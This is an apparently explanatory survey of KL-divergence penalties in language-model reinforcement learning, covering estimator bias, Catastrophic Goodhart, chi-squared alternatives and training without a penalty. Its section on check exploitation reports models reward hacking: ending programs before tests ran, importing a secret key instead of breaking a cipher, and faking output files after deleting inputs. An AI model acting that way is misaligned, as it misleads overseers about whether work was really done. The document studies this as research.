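k1 applies the definition of KL divergence to one sample. It is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average, but it is noisy because single log-ratios are often negative. k2 is never negative and less noisy, but its average is slightly wrong. k3 adds u − 1 to k1. Over the policy's own responses, the average of u is the sum of π · (π_ref / π), which is 1, so the extra term averages zero and k3 is also unbiased. The extra term is large when k1 is very negative, which removes much of the noise and keeps k3 from falling below zero.

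In the airport example, the optimal policy at β = 1 has a KL divergence of 0.32 from the reference model. The estimates for its three responses are as follows.

| Estimate | First response | Second response | Third response | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy's probability | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.53 | | |
| k1 | −1.03 | −0.03 | 0.97 | 0.32 | 0.77 |
| k2 | 0.53 | 0.0004 | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.22 |
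| k3 | 0.77 | 0.0004 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.26 |

Schulman tested the estimates on pairs of normal distributions. When the true divergence was 0.005, the standard deviation of k1 was 20 times the true value, compared with 1.4 times for k2 and k3. When the true divergence was 0.5, k2 was 25% too high on average, while k3 was unbiased and the least noisy. k3 is therefore a good way to measure KL divergence, but training needs the gradient of the divergence.

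### In the reward or in the loss

PPO-based training usually subtracts β · k1 from the reward and treats the result as a fixed score. GRPO instead adds β · k3 to the loss for each token, and the training software differentiates this term along with the rest of the loss. According to *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), InstructGPT used k1 and DeepSeekMath used k3.

Either placement supplies only part of the gradient. The KL divergence is the sum of π · k over all responses, where k is any unbiased estimate, so the product rule gives

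∇KL = average of k · ∇log π + average of ∇k.

The average of k · ∇log π reflects changes in how often the policy gives each response, and the average of ∇k reflects changes in the estimate for a given response. Putting the penalty in the reward produces only the average of k · ∇log π, while putting it in the loss produces only the average of ∇k, because the software then treats the sampled responses as fixed. Differentiating an unbiased estimate can therefore give a biased gradient. In *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, Tang and Munos (2025) found this mistake in several open-source projects and papers.

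For k1, ∇k is simply ∇log π, which averages zero. k1 therefore has the correct gradient in the reward, but in the loss it adds noise and no penalty at all. k2 in the loss has the gradient ℓ · ∇log π, which is also correct, even though k2 is a biased estimate of the divergence itself. For k3 in the loss,

average of ∇k3 = average of (1 − u) · ∇log π = −(sum of π_ref · ∇log π) = ∇KL(π_ref ‖ π).

This is the gradient of the divergence in the opposite direction, from the reference model to the policy.

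The next table shows the average push each version of the penalty gives to the three responses' parameters at the example policy. The policy produces the third response more often than the reference model does, so the penalty should push that response down and the other two up.

| Penalty at β = 1 | First response | Second response | Third response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact, k1 in the reward, or k2 in the loss | +0.24 | +0.10 | −0.34 |
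| k1 in the loss | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| k3 in the loss | +0.32 | +0.01 | −0.33 |
| k3 in the reward | −0.08 | +0.09 | −0.01 |

k3 in the reward pushes the first response in the wrong direction. The policy already gives this response much less often than the reference model, but k3 assigns it the largest penalty, 0.77. Subtracting that from the reward makes it rarer still. In general, the gradient of this version is ∇KL(π ‖ π_ref) − ∇KL(π_ref ‖ π), so it partly rewards the policy for abandoning the reference model's responses.

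Tang and Munos point out that the effect of k3 in the loss is accidental. The estimate ℓ + λ · (u − 1) is unbiased for any λ, but its gradient in the loss is λ · ∇KL(π_ref ‖ π). The whole penalty therefore comes from the term λ · (u − 1), which was added to reduce noise, and setting λ = 0 removes the penalty.

### Where training settles

Vojnovic and Yun worked out what GRPO's k3 term does to the final policy. They call KL(π_ref ‖ π) the "reverse" divergence, while most of the other papers here call it "forward" and reserve "reverse" for the penalty in the standard objective. With ordinary rewards and only the mean subtracted, the policy settles where

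π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) / (1 − (r(x, y) − average reward) / β).

The standard optimum multiplies the reference probability by an exponential of the reward, so a small β can nearly eliminate the worse responses. The k3 formula reduces them much less sharply. In the airport example, the three responses end up with these probabilities:

| β | Intended penalty | k3 in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.46, 0.31, 0.23 | 0.46, 0.31, 0.23 |
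| 1 | 0.18, 0.29, 0.53 | 0.21, 0.22, 0.57 |
| 0.1 | under 0.0001, 0.0001, 0.9999 | 0.025, 0.029, 0.946 |

At β = 1, both policies have an average proxy reward of about 1.35, but the k3 policy gives the correct short answer less often. The average true worth of its answers is 0.33, compared with 0.40 for the intended policy and 0.34 for the reference model. Other rewards could favour k3, but the example shows that two penalties with the same β can produce policies with nearly the same proxy reward but answers of different quality.

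The two divergences also treat rare tokens differently. Suppose the policy puts half its probability on a token that has a one-in-a-billion probability under the reference model, and leaves the relative probabilities of the other tokens unchanged. The intended divergence is then 9.7 nats. The opposite one is only 0.69, and would stay at 0.69 if the token were a thousand times rarer under the reference model. Penalising text that is improbable under the reference model kept the policies of Ziegler and colleagues readable, and k3 in the loss penalises such text only weakly. The weaker penalty may matter less in mathematics, where gibberish seldom passes the check, than with a learned reward model.

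GRPO also divides the advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards, which weakens the penalty as the policy becomes more consistent. Vojnovic and Yun show that, with large groups, the penalty's effective strength is β times that standard deviation. On a question that the policy answers correctly 99% of the time, the standard deviation is about 0.1, so the penalty has about a tenth of its nominal strength.

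The mistake is hard to notice when the model has drifted only a little from the reference, because the two divergences are then almost equal, as at β = 10 in the table. When Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics questions, using k3 in the loss gave much the same trade-off between reward and KL divergence as the correct gradient. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one by minimising the divergence between them. The correct gradient steadily reduced the divergence, but using k3 in the loss reduced it only slightly. They suspect that models could also drift far enough in long reinforcement-learning runs for the difference to matter, but they didn't test this.

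### The missing importance weight

GRPO usually samples a batch of responses and makes several updates from it, so after the first update the responses come from an older policy. Averaging k3 over them no longer estimates the current policy's KL divergence. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, point out that GRPO corrects for this in its reward term but not in its penalty. They multiply the penalty by ρ, the same probability ratio that GRPO already applies to each token's advantage:

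corrected penalty = ρ · k3.

Vojnovic and Yun propose the same change. It also corrects the gradient, even on the first update, when every ρ equals 1. ρ depends on the policy's parameters, so differentiating it supplies the missing average of k3 · ∇log π. The full gradient for one sampled token is

∇(ρ · k3) = ρ · ℓ · ∇log π.

The term u − 1, which distinguishes k3 from k1, has disappeared from the gradient. For a single token, the corrected k3 therefore gives exactly the same parameter update as k1 in the reward with the same weight. The lower noise that made k3 attractive for measuring divergence doesn't carry over to this gradient.

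Zhang and colleagues didn't isolate the effect of the correction in their experiments. They trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, and tested it on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. The table gives accuracy after 400 training steps. It includes two of their methods, which have correct gradients for opposite directions of the KL divergence.

| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
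|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 37.5% | 33.5% |
| DAPO | 54.4% | 44.7% |
| Divergence from reference to policy | 59.1% | 48.3% |
| Divergence from policy to reference | 57.1% | 50.7% |

Their methods also used DAPO's filtering of questions, a different clipping rule and a reference model updated during training. DAPO alone accounts for most of the improvement over GRPO. Neither direction of the KL divergence was better on both tests, so the opposite divergence isn't necessarily a bad penalty when someone implements it deliberately.

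Even the corrected version leaves out part of the gradient of the KL divergence over whole responses. Choosing one token affects which tokens come later, and when the penalty is part of the reward, each token is also penalized for the divergence that follows it. GRPO's penalty counts only the divergence at the token itself. If an ordinary word leads the policy into a paragraph that the reference model would be very unlikely to write, a penalty in the reward discourages that word, but GRPO's penalty doesn't.

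In *EMA Policy Gradient*, Zhang and Ba (2026) consider this an advantage for reasoning, where responses are long and the rewards reliable. They recommend keeping the penalty in the loss, with a corrected estimate for each token. Their main results also depend on a moving reference model, so those results are weak evidence on this question.

Computing k3 over the whole response at once creates another problem, because u can become very large. If the log-ratio of a response is −20, k2 is 200 but k3 is about 485 million. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025), which studies language models that refine many tokens in parallel, uses k2 for this reason. k2 was the most reliable of the three estimators in its tests on Sudoku puzzles.

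### Comparing the estimates in training

*A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) most directly tests which estimate to use and where to put it. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 mathematics questions with a right-or-wrong reward. They put k1 or k3 in either the reward or the loss, and set β to 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 or 1. In the main runs, each update used fresh responses from the current policy, so old samples did not affect the comparison.

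With k1 in the loss, Qwen's training became unstable at the two larger values of β, and Llama's at every value except 0.1. In theory, the gradient of k1 averages zero, so it adds noise but no penalty, and that noise is the likely cause of the instability. In the stable runs, Qwen performed about as well as it did without a penalty, as expected. When the researchers made four updates from each batch, Qwen's training collapsed at every β.

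k3 in the reward caused partial or complete collapse in both models at every β. This fits the gradient in the airport example, which drives the policy further from the reference model on responses it has already made rare.

k1 in the reward and k3 in the loss both trained stably. The researchers compared them on two sets of mathematics problems and on college-level questions in physics, chemistry and biology, which were outside the training domain. k1 in the reward did better on all of them with both models. At β = 0.05, its average relative advantage was as follows.

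| Model | Mathematics | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.2% | 19.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 15.9% | 3.7% |

The advantage outside the training domain was large for Qwen but small for Llama, so these results don't establish that a correct gradient mainly helps with unfamiliar tasks. Using the same β doesn't make the two penalties equally strong. Raising β lowered accuracy with both penalties, so k3 in the loss might have done better at a smaller β than the researchers tried. They measured the policies' entropy and their divergence from the reference model, but neither explained the difference in accuracy.

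A further experiment helps separate the effect of the estimate from the effect of its gradient. Adding k3 to both the reward and the loss gives it the correct gradient, because this supplies both averages in the product rule. With Qwen at β = 0.1, this version beat k3 in the loss alone. It also beat k1 in the reward on the science questions, but k1 in the reward remained the best on mathematics. The results support using a correct gradient more than they support any particular estimate.

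The researchers also trained two Qwen models on responses that could come from policies up to ten updates old. Training was unstable without a penalty. Putting k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss stabilised it, while the other two versions did not. The older samples made every version's gradient inexact, but k1 in the reward again gave the better final accuracy. A KL penalty can therefore help keep training stable even when the reward comes from a reliable check.

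### DeepSeek's correction

DeepSeek changed its KL estimator between two model reports. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes GRPO with the uncorrected k3 penalty. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) multiplies k3 by ρ, the correction Zhang and colleagues proposed, and attributes more stable convergence to it.

According to *DeepSeek-V3.2*, the old gradient caused the most trouble when the policy sampled a token to which it gave a much lower probability than the reference model did. Suppose the reference model gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the policy gives it 0.001. With k3 in the loss, the weight on ∇log π is 1 − u, or −499. With a correct gradient, the weight is the log-ratio, −6.2. The policy rarely samples such a token, but when it does, the uncorrected penalty causes a huge update that raises the token's probability. *DeepSeek-V3.2* says these noisy updates build up and make later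 samples worse.

The new version of GRPO also subtracts the group's mean reward without dividing by the standard deviation. Vojnovic and Yun had already shown that both changes together make GRPO's objective the same as RLHF's, apart from clipping and the treatment of separate tokens. DeepSeek's later method therefore follows the original penalised objective more closely than the GRPO used for its well-known reasoning models.

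The DeepSeek researchers found that the best penalty strength varied by domain, and that a weak penalty or none could give better results in mathematics. They introduced the corrected estimate alongside several other changes meant to stabilise training. Their discussion of the penalty includes no separate measurements of the correction's effect, so it is unclear how much the correction contributed.

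### Findings that may depend on the estimate

*What Broke & Why*, a collection of practical lessons from November 2026, reports that nearly every GRPO implementation still uses k3 in the loss despite the correction. It recommends putting k1 in the reward until software libraries adopt the weighted version, and recording which estimate a training run used and whether it was in the reward or the loss.

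Moving the penalty into GRPO's reward can create a new problem if the program still divides by the rewards' standard deviation. Suppose all four answers in a group are right, so their rewards differ only by β · k1. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels β, so the penalty produces a full-sized update no matter how small β is. The experiments in *A Comedy of Estimators* avoided this problem by using methods that skip this division.

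Some published findings about the penalty could therefore reflect its implementation. An experiment that put k1 in the loss and found that the penalty made no difference had effectively compared two runs without a penalty. Comparing ordinary GRPO with and without its penalty tests the k3 term, which penalizes the opposite divergence and occasionally produces huge updates. This comparison can show whether that term is worth keeping, but not whether the intended KL penalty is useful. Instability at a large β is especially hard to interpret, since a faulty gradient alone can cause it.

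The early OpenAI results don't have this problem, because those teams subtracted β times the log-ratio from the reward. DPO doesn't have it either, because its loss uses the log-ratios directly, without estimating a KL divergence. The finding that training on mathematics needs little or no penalty doesn't seem to depend on the faulty gradient. DeepSeek reported it for training with the corrected estimate, and in *A Comedy of Estimators*, raising β lowered accuracy even with k1 in the reward.

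## A proof that the KL penalty can fail

Even a correctly computed KL penalty can let a policy exploit a flawed reward. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if very large errors in the reward are common enough, some policies earn an enormous proxy reward while staying almost identical to the reference model and doing no better than it by the true standard. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target.

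They split the proxy reward into two parts:

proxy reward = true value + error.

The result depends on the tail of the error, meaning how quickly the probability of an error falls as its size grows.

### Light and heavy tails

An error is heavy-tailed if, for every positive number c,

exp(c · m) · P(error > m)

grows without limit as m increases. The probability of an error above m then falls more slowly than any exponential. Otherwise the error is light-tailed. Normal distributions are light-tailed, and so are exponential ones. With a standard deviation of 1, a normal variable exceeds 10 about once in 10^23 draws. If P(error > m) is 1/m² instead, the error exceeds 10 once in 100 draws and 1,000 once in a million.

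There are only finitely many texts up to a given length, so their rewards have a maximum and can't strictly be heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues call a reward effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large values and a heavy-tailed distribution fits it well over its actual range.

### The theorems and their assumptions

Suppose the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference model and has a finite average. Then for any average reward, however high, and any KL divergence above zero, however small, some policy has a higher average reward and a smaller divergence from the reference model. This theorem doesn't require the error to be independent of the true value. The version for language models assumes only that the reward depends on the finished text.

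Kwa and colleagues prove, however, that if true value is light-tailed, a policy can raise its average only by a limited amount at a given KL divergence, and that this amount shrinks to zero as the divergence does. So if errors make the proxy reward heavy-tailed but true value is light-tailed, the proxy reward can grow without limit while the average true value ends up no higher than the reference model's. They call this catastrophic Goodhart.

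The penalty works much better when the error and the true value are both light-tailed and independent of each other. If true value also has no upper limit, the optimal policy's average true value grows without limit as β approaches zero. Independence matters because the optimal policy multiplies each response's probability by

exp((true value + error) / β) = exp(true value / β) · exp(error / β).

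When the two parts are independent, the second factor doesn't change how strongly the policy favours high true value.

If the reward is heavy-tailed, the partition function Z(x) is infinite for every β. The penalised objective then has no maximum, and the formula for the optimal policy does not apply.

### A thousand points of reward for 0.02 nats

Suppose the reference model gives responses with a proxy reward of M = 10^6 a probability of 10^−12, and a new policy produces them one time in a thousand. The average proxy reward rises by about 0.001 · 10^6 = 1,000. The KL divergence is

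0.001 · log(10^−3 / 10^−12) + 0.999 · log(0.999) ≈ 0.0207 − 0.0010 ≈ 0.02 nats.

The other 999 responses in a thousand are unchanged, so if true value runs from 0 to 10, its average can't move by more than 0.01. The change improves the penalised objective at any β below about 50,000.

If the probability under the reference model is instead exp(−10^6), the log-ratio for these responses is nearly a million rather than 21, and the same change increases the KL divergence by about 1,000 nats.

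The next table repeats the calculation for larger rewards. The policy produces the responses less often as M grows, so the average proxy reward rises by 1,000 in every case.

| M | Probability under the policy | KL divergence if the reference probability is 1/M² | KL divergence if it is exp(−M) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^6 | 10^−3 | 0.02 | 1,000 |
| 10^9 | 10^−6 | 0.00003 | 1,000 |
| 10^12 | 10^−9 | 0.00000003 | 1,000 |

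With a heavy tail, a policy can make the divergence arbitrarily small by choosing rarer and more extreme responses, whereas doing this with the exponential tail leaves the divergence unchanged. The proof of the heavy-tail theorem uses the same construction, raising the total probability of all rewards above M to a constant divided by M.

### Whether training would find such a policy

The theorem shows that these policies exist, but not that an optimiser will find one. Kwa and colleagues expect that under the ordinary penalised objective, the reward and the KL divergence would more likely grow together, so true value could also rise. They consider failure more likely when developers cap the divergence or steer it toward a target, as Ziegler and colleagues did. A cap on the divergence limits how far light-tailed true value can rise, but the proxy reward can keep growing through more extreme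 errors.

To see the effect in practice, Kwa and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model with PPO. They used a reward model as a stand-in for true value and added an artificial heavy-tailed error based on how often the word "the" appeared. A controller adjusted the penalty to aim for a KL divergence of 0.5. Midway through training, the text was reasonable but used "the" more than usual. Later the policy filled its responses with the word, and the proxy reward passed 10^9. They note that clipping the reward would have prevented this.

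They also simulated best-of-n sampling with independent true values and errors, for n up to 65,536. With normal errors, the true value of the selected sample kept rising. With lognormal or moderately heavy-tailed errors, it rose at first, but in five of six cases it began to fall at around n = 100 to 1,000. With extremely heavy-tailed errors, it never rose noticeably above its starting point. In all but the extremely heavy-tailed case, the true values had twice the standard deviation of the errors. A proxy can therefore be mostly right about ordinary responses and still fail under strong selection.

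### The tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues tested two public reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. They used both models to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and Starling to score 16,000 responses written by Llama 7B-chat. Pythia's scores for random tokens and Starling's scores for the Llama responses looked roughly normal. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous, with more extreme values than a normal distribution would produce. The Llama responses are the more relevant test because the theorem concerns rewards under a realistic reference model.

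A sample of 16,000 can't reveal much about responses with a probability of 10^−12, so they also searched for token sequences that Starling scored highly. The highest-scoring one had a log-probability of about −1,340 under Llama. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and gain only about 0.026 in average reward. The search found nothing like the worked example, where reward rises with little KL divergence, though it covered a tiny part of the space of possible texts.

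Light-tailed rewards suggest light-tailed errors, since a heavy-tailed error would normally make the total reward heavy-tailed too. But they don't establish that the error is independent of true value, and the favourable theorem requires both. Gold reward does fall in experiments with reward models, and Kwa and colleagues suspect that dependence between error and true value is the reason. In one of their examples, true value is normal with a standard deviation of 1. The error has a standard deviation of 2 when true value is between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. The error averages zero at every true value, yet nearly all the highest proxy scores come from responses in that range with large errors. As selection gets stricter, the average true value of the selected responses approaches 1 instead of growing without limit. The paper gives the limit as 0, but selection favours the upper end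 of the range.

The measurements also cover only two reward models, and later rewards may behave differently. Kwa and colleagues give the example of an agent rewarded with trading profits, which are known to be heavy-tailed. The theorem would not apply if the reward were limited to a fixed range, but the agent would then have no incentive to keep a huge loss from growing larger. Right-or-wrong rewards are already bounded, so they can't cause this form of catastrophic Goodhart, although the check that marks answers right or wrong may still make mistakes.

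More recent work partly supports the finding of light tails. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) report that common open reward models often look roughly light-tailed on prompts like those they were trained on. In one set of experiments, they made the rewards heavy-tailed artificially. In another, they used chosen tokens to exploit a reward model's weaknesses, which produced heavy-tailed scores. Ordinary samples may therefore be a poor guide to the scores an optimiser can find.

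*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) estimates the reward tail separately for each prompt and uses the estimate to set how strongly to favour high-scoring responses. But it scales rewards to between 0 and 1, and calls a tail heavy when many responses score near the maximum. Its measurements therefore don't show whether rewards are heavy-tailed in the sense the theorem requires.

### A penalty that grows faster for rare responses

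One reply to these failures is that KL is the wrong divergence. The chi-squared divergence averages the probability ratio itself instead of its logarithm:

χ² = average of π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) − 1,

where the average is over the policy's own responses. If the policy makes a response a billion times as likely, the log-ratio is 20.7, but the ratio is a billion. In the worked example the KL divergence is 0.02 and χ² is about a million. χ² stays at a million in all three rows of the table, so the policy can no longer get the same gain more cheaply by choosing rarer responses.

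In general, the gain in average reward is at most √χ² times the reward's standard deviation under the reference model. This limit is useful only if the standard deviation is finite. If the reference probability of a reward M were 1/M^1.5, a gain of 1,000 would need a χ² of 1,000 at M = 10^6 but only 1 at M = 10^12, so the chi-squared penalty would fail too.

Zhang, Li and colleagues prove a related result for the Rényi divergences, a family that includes log(1 + χ²) and has KL as a limiting case. Every Rényi divergence of order above 1 limits the proxy reward for a broad class of heavy tails, though not for tails as heavy as those in the table. In their experiments, proxy and gold rewards agreed more closely under higher-order Rényi penalties than under KL.

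### Adding chi-squared to DPO

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) applies the chi-squared divergence to training on a fixed set of comparisons. It first appeared in July 2024, the same month as *Catastrophic Goodhart*, but it addresses a different problem, which is that the dataset may contain too little information about some responses. Heavy tails can't occur in its setting because the rewards are bounded.

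Their method, χPO, changes one part of DPO. Where DPO uses the log-ratio, χPO uses

φ(z) = z + log z, where z = π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x),

and it also limits how large the difference between the two responses' implicit rewards can get. This corresponds to a penalty of β · (χ²/2 + KL). They keep the KL term because chi-squared alone can set a response's probability to exactly zero, which breaks the derivation that turns a policy into an implicit reward.

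The extra z changes how much a high reward can raise a response's probability. If rewards lie between 0 and R, the optimal policy under the KL penalty can multiply a probability by up to about exp(R/β). Under the mixed penalty, the limit is about 1 + R/β, up to a constant factor. With R = 1 and β = 0.05, exp(R/β) is about 485 million and 1 + R/β is 21.

Chi-squared is also a natural measure of how far to trust a reward model. If its errors have a root-mean-square size of e on the reference model's responses, their average size on the policy's responses is at most

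e · √(1 + χ²).

A policy with a χ² of 24 can therefore have an average error of up to five times e. KL divergence gives no such limit, because it can be tiny even when the policy shifts probability toward the few responses with huge errors.

### What the guarantee requires

Huang and colleagues prove that χPO competes with any policy that the data cover well. For a comparison policy π′, they define coverage as

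C = average of π′(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) over the responses of π′,

which equals 1 plus the χ² divergence of π′ from the reference model. With n comparisons and a suitable β, the trained policy's true reward falls short of that of π′ by at most an amount proportional to √(C/n). A policy that always gives a response the reference model produces half the time has C = 2, while one that always gives a one-in-a-million response has C = 1,000,000 and needs vastly more data. Only π′ has to be well covered. The comparable guarantees for DPO depend on the worst-covered policy that training could produce.

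The proof assumes that the comparisons use responses sampled from the reference model, that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, and that the network can represent the optimal policy under the mixed penalty. The bound contains a factor of exp(2R), which is already about 22,000 at R = 5. The best β depends on C and other quantities that developers don't know.

The 2024 version of the paper illustrates the difference with four responses. With ten comparisons, the reference model gives a safe response worth 0.5 half the time and a worthless one 40% of the time. It gives each of two rare responses 5% of the time, one worth 1 and the other 0. Suppose neither rare response appears in the data and the fitted reward swaps their values. At β = 0.1, DPO's policy gives the bad rare response 94% of the time, and χPO's gives it 26% of the time. A larger β helps DPO, but no value makes it give the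 safe response more than 63% of the time, while χPO can reach about 73%. In a related construction, as the number of comparisons n grows, DPO's shortfall with the best β shrinks only in proportion to 1/log n, while χPO's shrinks as 1/√n.

Chi-squared helps much less when the response with an inflated score is common. In the airport example, the reference model writes the invented timetable one time in five. With the mixed penalty at β = 0.1, the optimal policy still writes it 99% of the time.

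### A bound on true reward

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start from a proxy that may be wrong for any reason but is correlated with true reward on the reference model's responses. Let k be that correlation, and let s_true and s_proxy be the two rewards' standard deviations there. They prove that

true gain / s_true ≥ (1/k) · [proxy gain / s_proxy − √((1 − k²) · χ²)].

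In the airport example, k is only 0.41. The optimal policy at β = 1 has a proxy gain of 0.65 and a χ² of 0.75, so the bound guarantees a true gain of at least 0.048. The actual gain is 0.058. At β = 0.1, the bound guarantees only that the loss won't exceed 0.165, and the actual loss is 0.14. A developer could use the bound to decide when to stop, but estimating k requires some measurements of true reward.

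### Experiments with chi-squared penalties

Huang and colleagues compared χPO with DPO on the Reddit summaries, using three runs for each setting. The table gives win rates after training.

| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

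At the usual DPO setting, β = 0.05 and one pass, χPO and DPO are tied within measurement error. χPO degrades far less with longer training or a small β, although it also gets worse by the fourth pass at β = 0.05. Part of this advantage comes from χPO's stronger penalty at the same β. The experiment shows that χPO is less sensitive to poorly chosen settings, but it doesn't show that χPO's best policy is better than DPO's.

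Laidlaw and colleagues tuned each penalty separately, which makes the comparison fairer. They used PPO with a small reward model as the proxy and a larger one as the gold reward. Over five runs, the median gold reward was 16.94 with chi-squared and 16.81 with KL, compared with 16.37 for the reference model and 9.16 without a penalty. The standard deviation between runs was 0.07 for chi-squared and 0.27 for KL, so chi-squared was steadier, but its lead was small compared with the gain from using either penalty.

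In Laidlaw and colleagues' control tasks, where each action changes the situation the policy faces next, what the penalty measured often mattered more than which divergence it used. For a simulated insulin controller, penalising differences in the choice of action did not improve on the starting policy with either KL or chi-squared. Penalising differences in the situations and actions the controller encountered worked with both, and chi-squared did only slightly better than KL. The two measurements are equivalent for a single response to a prompt, but the researchers expect them to differ for agents that hold long conversations or use tools.

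Researchers have continued to develop the chi-squared approach. For instance, *SquareχPO* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) adapts χPO to corrupted or privacy-protected labels. But Lambert reports that KL is still the usual penalty in RLHF as of 2026, and that researchers drop many alternatives by the next model in the same line of research.

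## Reasoning models trained without a KL penalty

Many developers now train on verifiable rewards without a divergence penalty. They set β to zero and delete the reference model, so nothing in the objective pulls the policy back toward its starting point. The practice spread in 2025 with reasoning models, which write out long solutions before they answer, and by 2026 developers were also using it to train agents that use tools.

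### The reasons developers gave

Yu and colleagues at ByteDance and Tsinghua University introduced DAPO, one of the first widely copied recipes without a KL penalty, in March 2025. They argued that RLHF is meant to change a model's behaviour without moving it far from the initial model, but training for long reasoning can move the policy a long way, so it doesn't need the penalty.

DAPO makes four other changes to GRPO. It replaces groups whose answers all get the same reward, gives every token in a batch equal weight, lowers the reward of overlong answers, and lets a token's probability rise by 28% per update but fall by only 20%. A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters solved 50% of the AIME 2024 problems after DAPO and 30% after plain GRPO. Yu and colleagues added these four changes one at a time to measure their effects but didn't separately test removing the KL penalty, so the 20-point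 gain can't be credited to its removal.

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, the paper behind Dr. GRPO, appeared in the same month and gave a different reason for dropping the penalty. The penalty keeps the policy near text that a learned reward model can judge, which is unnecessary when a rule checks each answer against the known solution. Dropping the penalty also saves the memory and computation that the reference model uses.

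Other developers soon treated leaving out the KL penalty as normal. Zhipu AI's report on GLM-4.5 (2025) describes a version of GRPO without the KL term, and the Allen Institute for AI's report on Olmo 3 (2025) calls the omission common practice. The Olmo 3 report says that removing the term allows freer updates and did not cause over-optimisation or instability.

By 2026, developers often removed the KL penalty to speed up training. According to Lambert, GLM-5 removed it "to accelerate RL improvement", and Moonshot AI's Kimi models, from K2 to K3, use neither a KL penalty nor a reference model. *Kimi K3* (2026) describes a 2.8-trillion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning on general, agentic and coding tasks, so the practice now extends beyond mathematics and small experiments.

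These reports give three separate arguments for dropping the KL penalty: a check is harder to exploit than a reward model, a model has to move far from its starting point to learn to reason, and the reference model takes too much memory and compute.

### How hard checks are to exploit

If a check gave a reward of 1 to exactly the answers people want, the proxy reward would match the true reward, and over-optimisation couldn't happen. Comparing a final number with the known answer comes close to such a check.

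Checks on programs leave more ways to pass without solving the task. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2025 that a reasoning model in training had learned to end a program before all the tests ran, in a way the system counted as a pass. In *Tmax*, Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained agents to carry out tasks by typing commands into a terminal. They had a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, examine the 14,601 tasks they had originally generated. It flagged 76.4% as having checks too weak to show that the agent had finished the task, and another 10.9% as leaving the answer or the tests where the agent could find them. It found no problem with 7.7%.

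Training with weak checks can still improve a model. A 9-billion-parameter Qwen model that trained on the original tasks improved from 16.1% to 28.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a separate benchmark with its own checks, so it must have learned more than tricks. But a light inspection of the trained model's attempts at an earlier version of the benchmark found two clear cases of cheating. In one, the agent imported the secret key from the program's internals instead of breaking the cipher. It called this cheating in its written reasoning before it submitted the solution. In the other, the agent accidentally deleted the documents it was meant to process, created placeholder files with the same names and wrote the results by hand. Both attempts scored zero, but weaker checks might have passed them.

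A KL penalty keeps such tricks rare where honest solutions are common, but gives little protection on hard tasks, where it is most tempting to rely on a weak check. Suppose the starting model solves a programming task properly 10% of the time and passes it with a trick 0.1% of the time. Both kinds of answer get a reward of 1, so the optimal policy under the penalty multiplies their probabilities by the same factor, and the trick accounts for about 1% of the passing answers whatever the value of β. If the starting model can't solve the task properly at all but still finds the trick 0.1% of the time, the optimal policy at β = 0.1 uses the trick 96% of the time.

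The argument from checks also doesn't explain every case in which developers now train without a reference model. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) gives a training objective with no penalty for drifting from a fixed reference, yet it describes using language models to score qualities such as helpfulness and the appearance of the finished work. These judges are learned rewards, which policies can exploit, as the falling gold ratings in Raychev and colleagues' story-writing experiment showed. Kimi's developers use several alternative scoring guides to make this harder.

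### How far reasoning has to move

Learning to reason may not require moving far from the starting model. With a right-or-wrong reward, the optimal policy under the KL penalty multiplies the odds of a right answer by exp(1/β), which is about 485 million at β = 0.05. If the starting model answers a question correctly once in a million attempts, the optimal policy answers it correctly 99.8% of the time. Raising accuracy from 10% to 90% can take as little as 1.8 nats of divergence, however long the answers are, if the policy changes only how often it gets the question right.

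Real training also changes many other things, and in long answers the small changes add up. If the log-ratio averages 0.002 per token, a solution of 10,000 tokens has a divergence of 20 nats. With β = 0.05, a penalty in the reward then subtracts 1, which cancels the reward for a right answer, even if most of the drift is harmless changes of wording. GRPO's usual penalty averages over the tokens, so it doesn't grow with length in this way. The problem is therefore more that the penalty applies equally to all drift than that good reasoning lies far from the starting model.

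Experiments mostly favour a small β or none. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, raising β lowered accuracy on mathematics even with a correct gradient. Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026) also found in *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* that a lower β gave better and more stable results on 500 mathematics problems. They had sharpened the reference model by raising its probabilities to a power, so their result may be partly due to the unusual reference.

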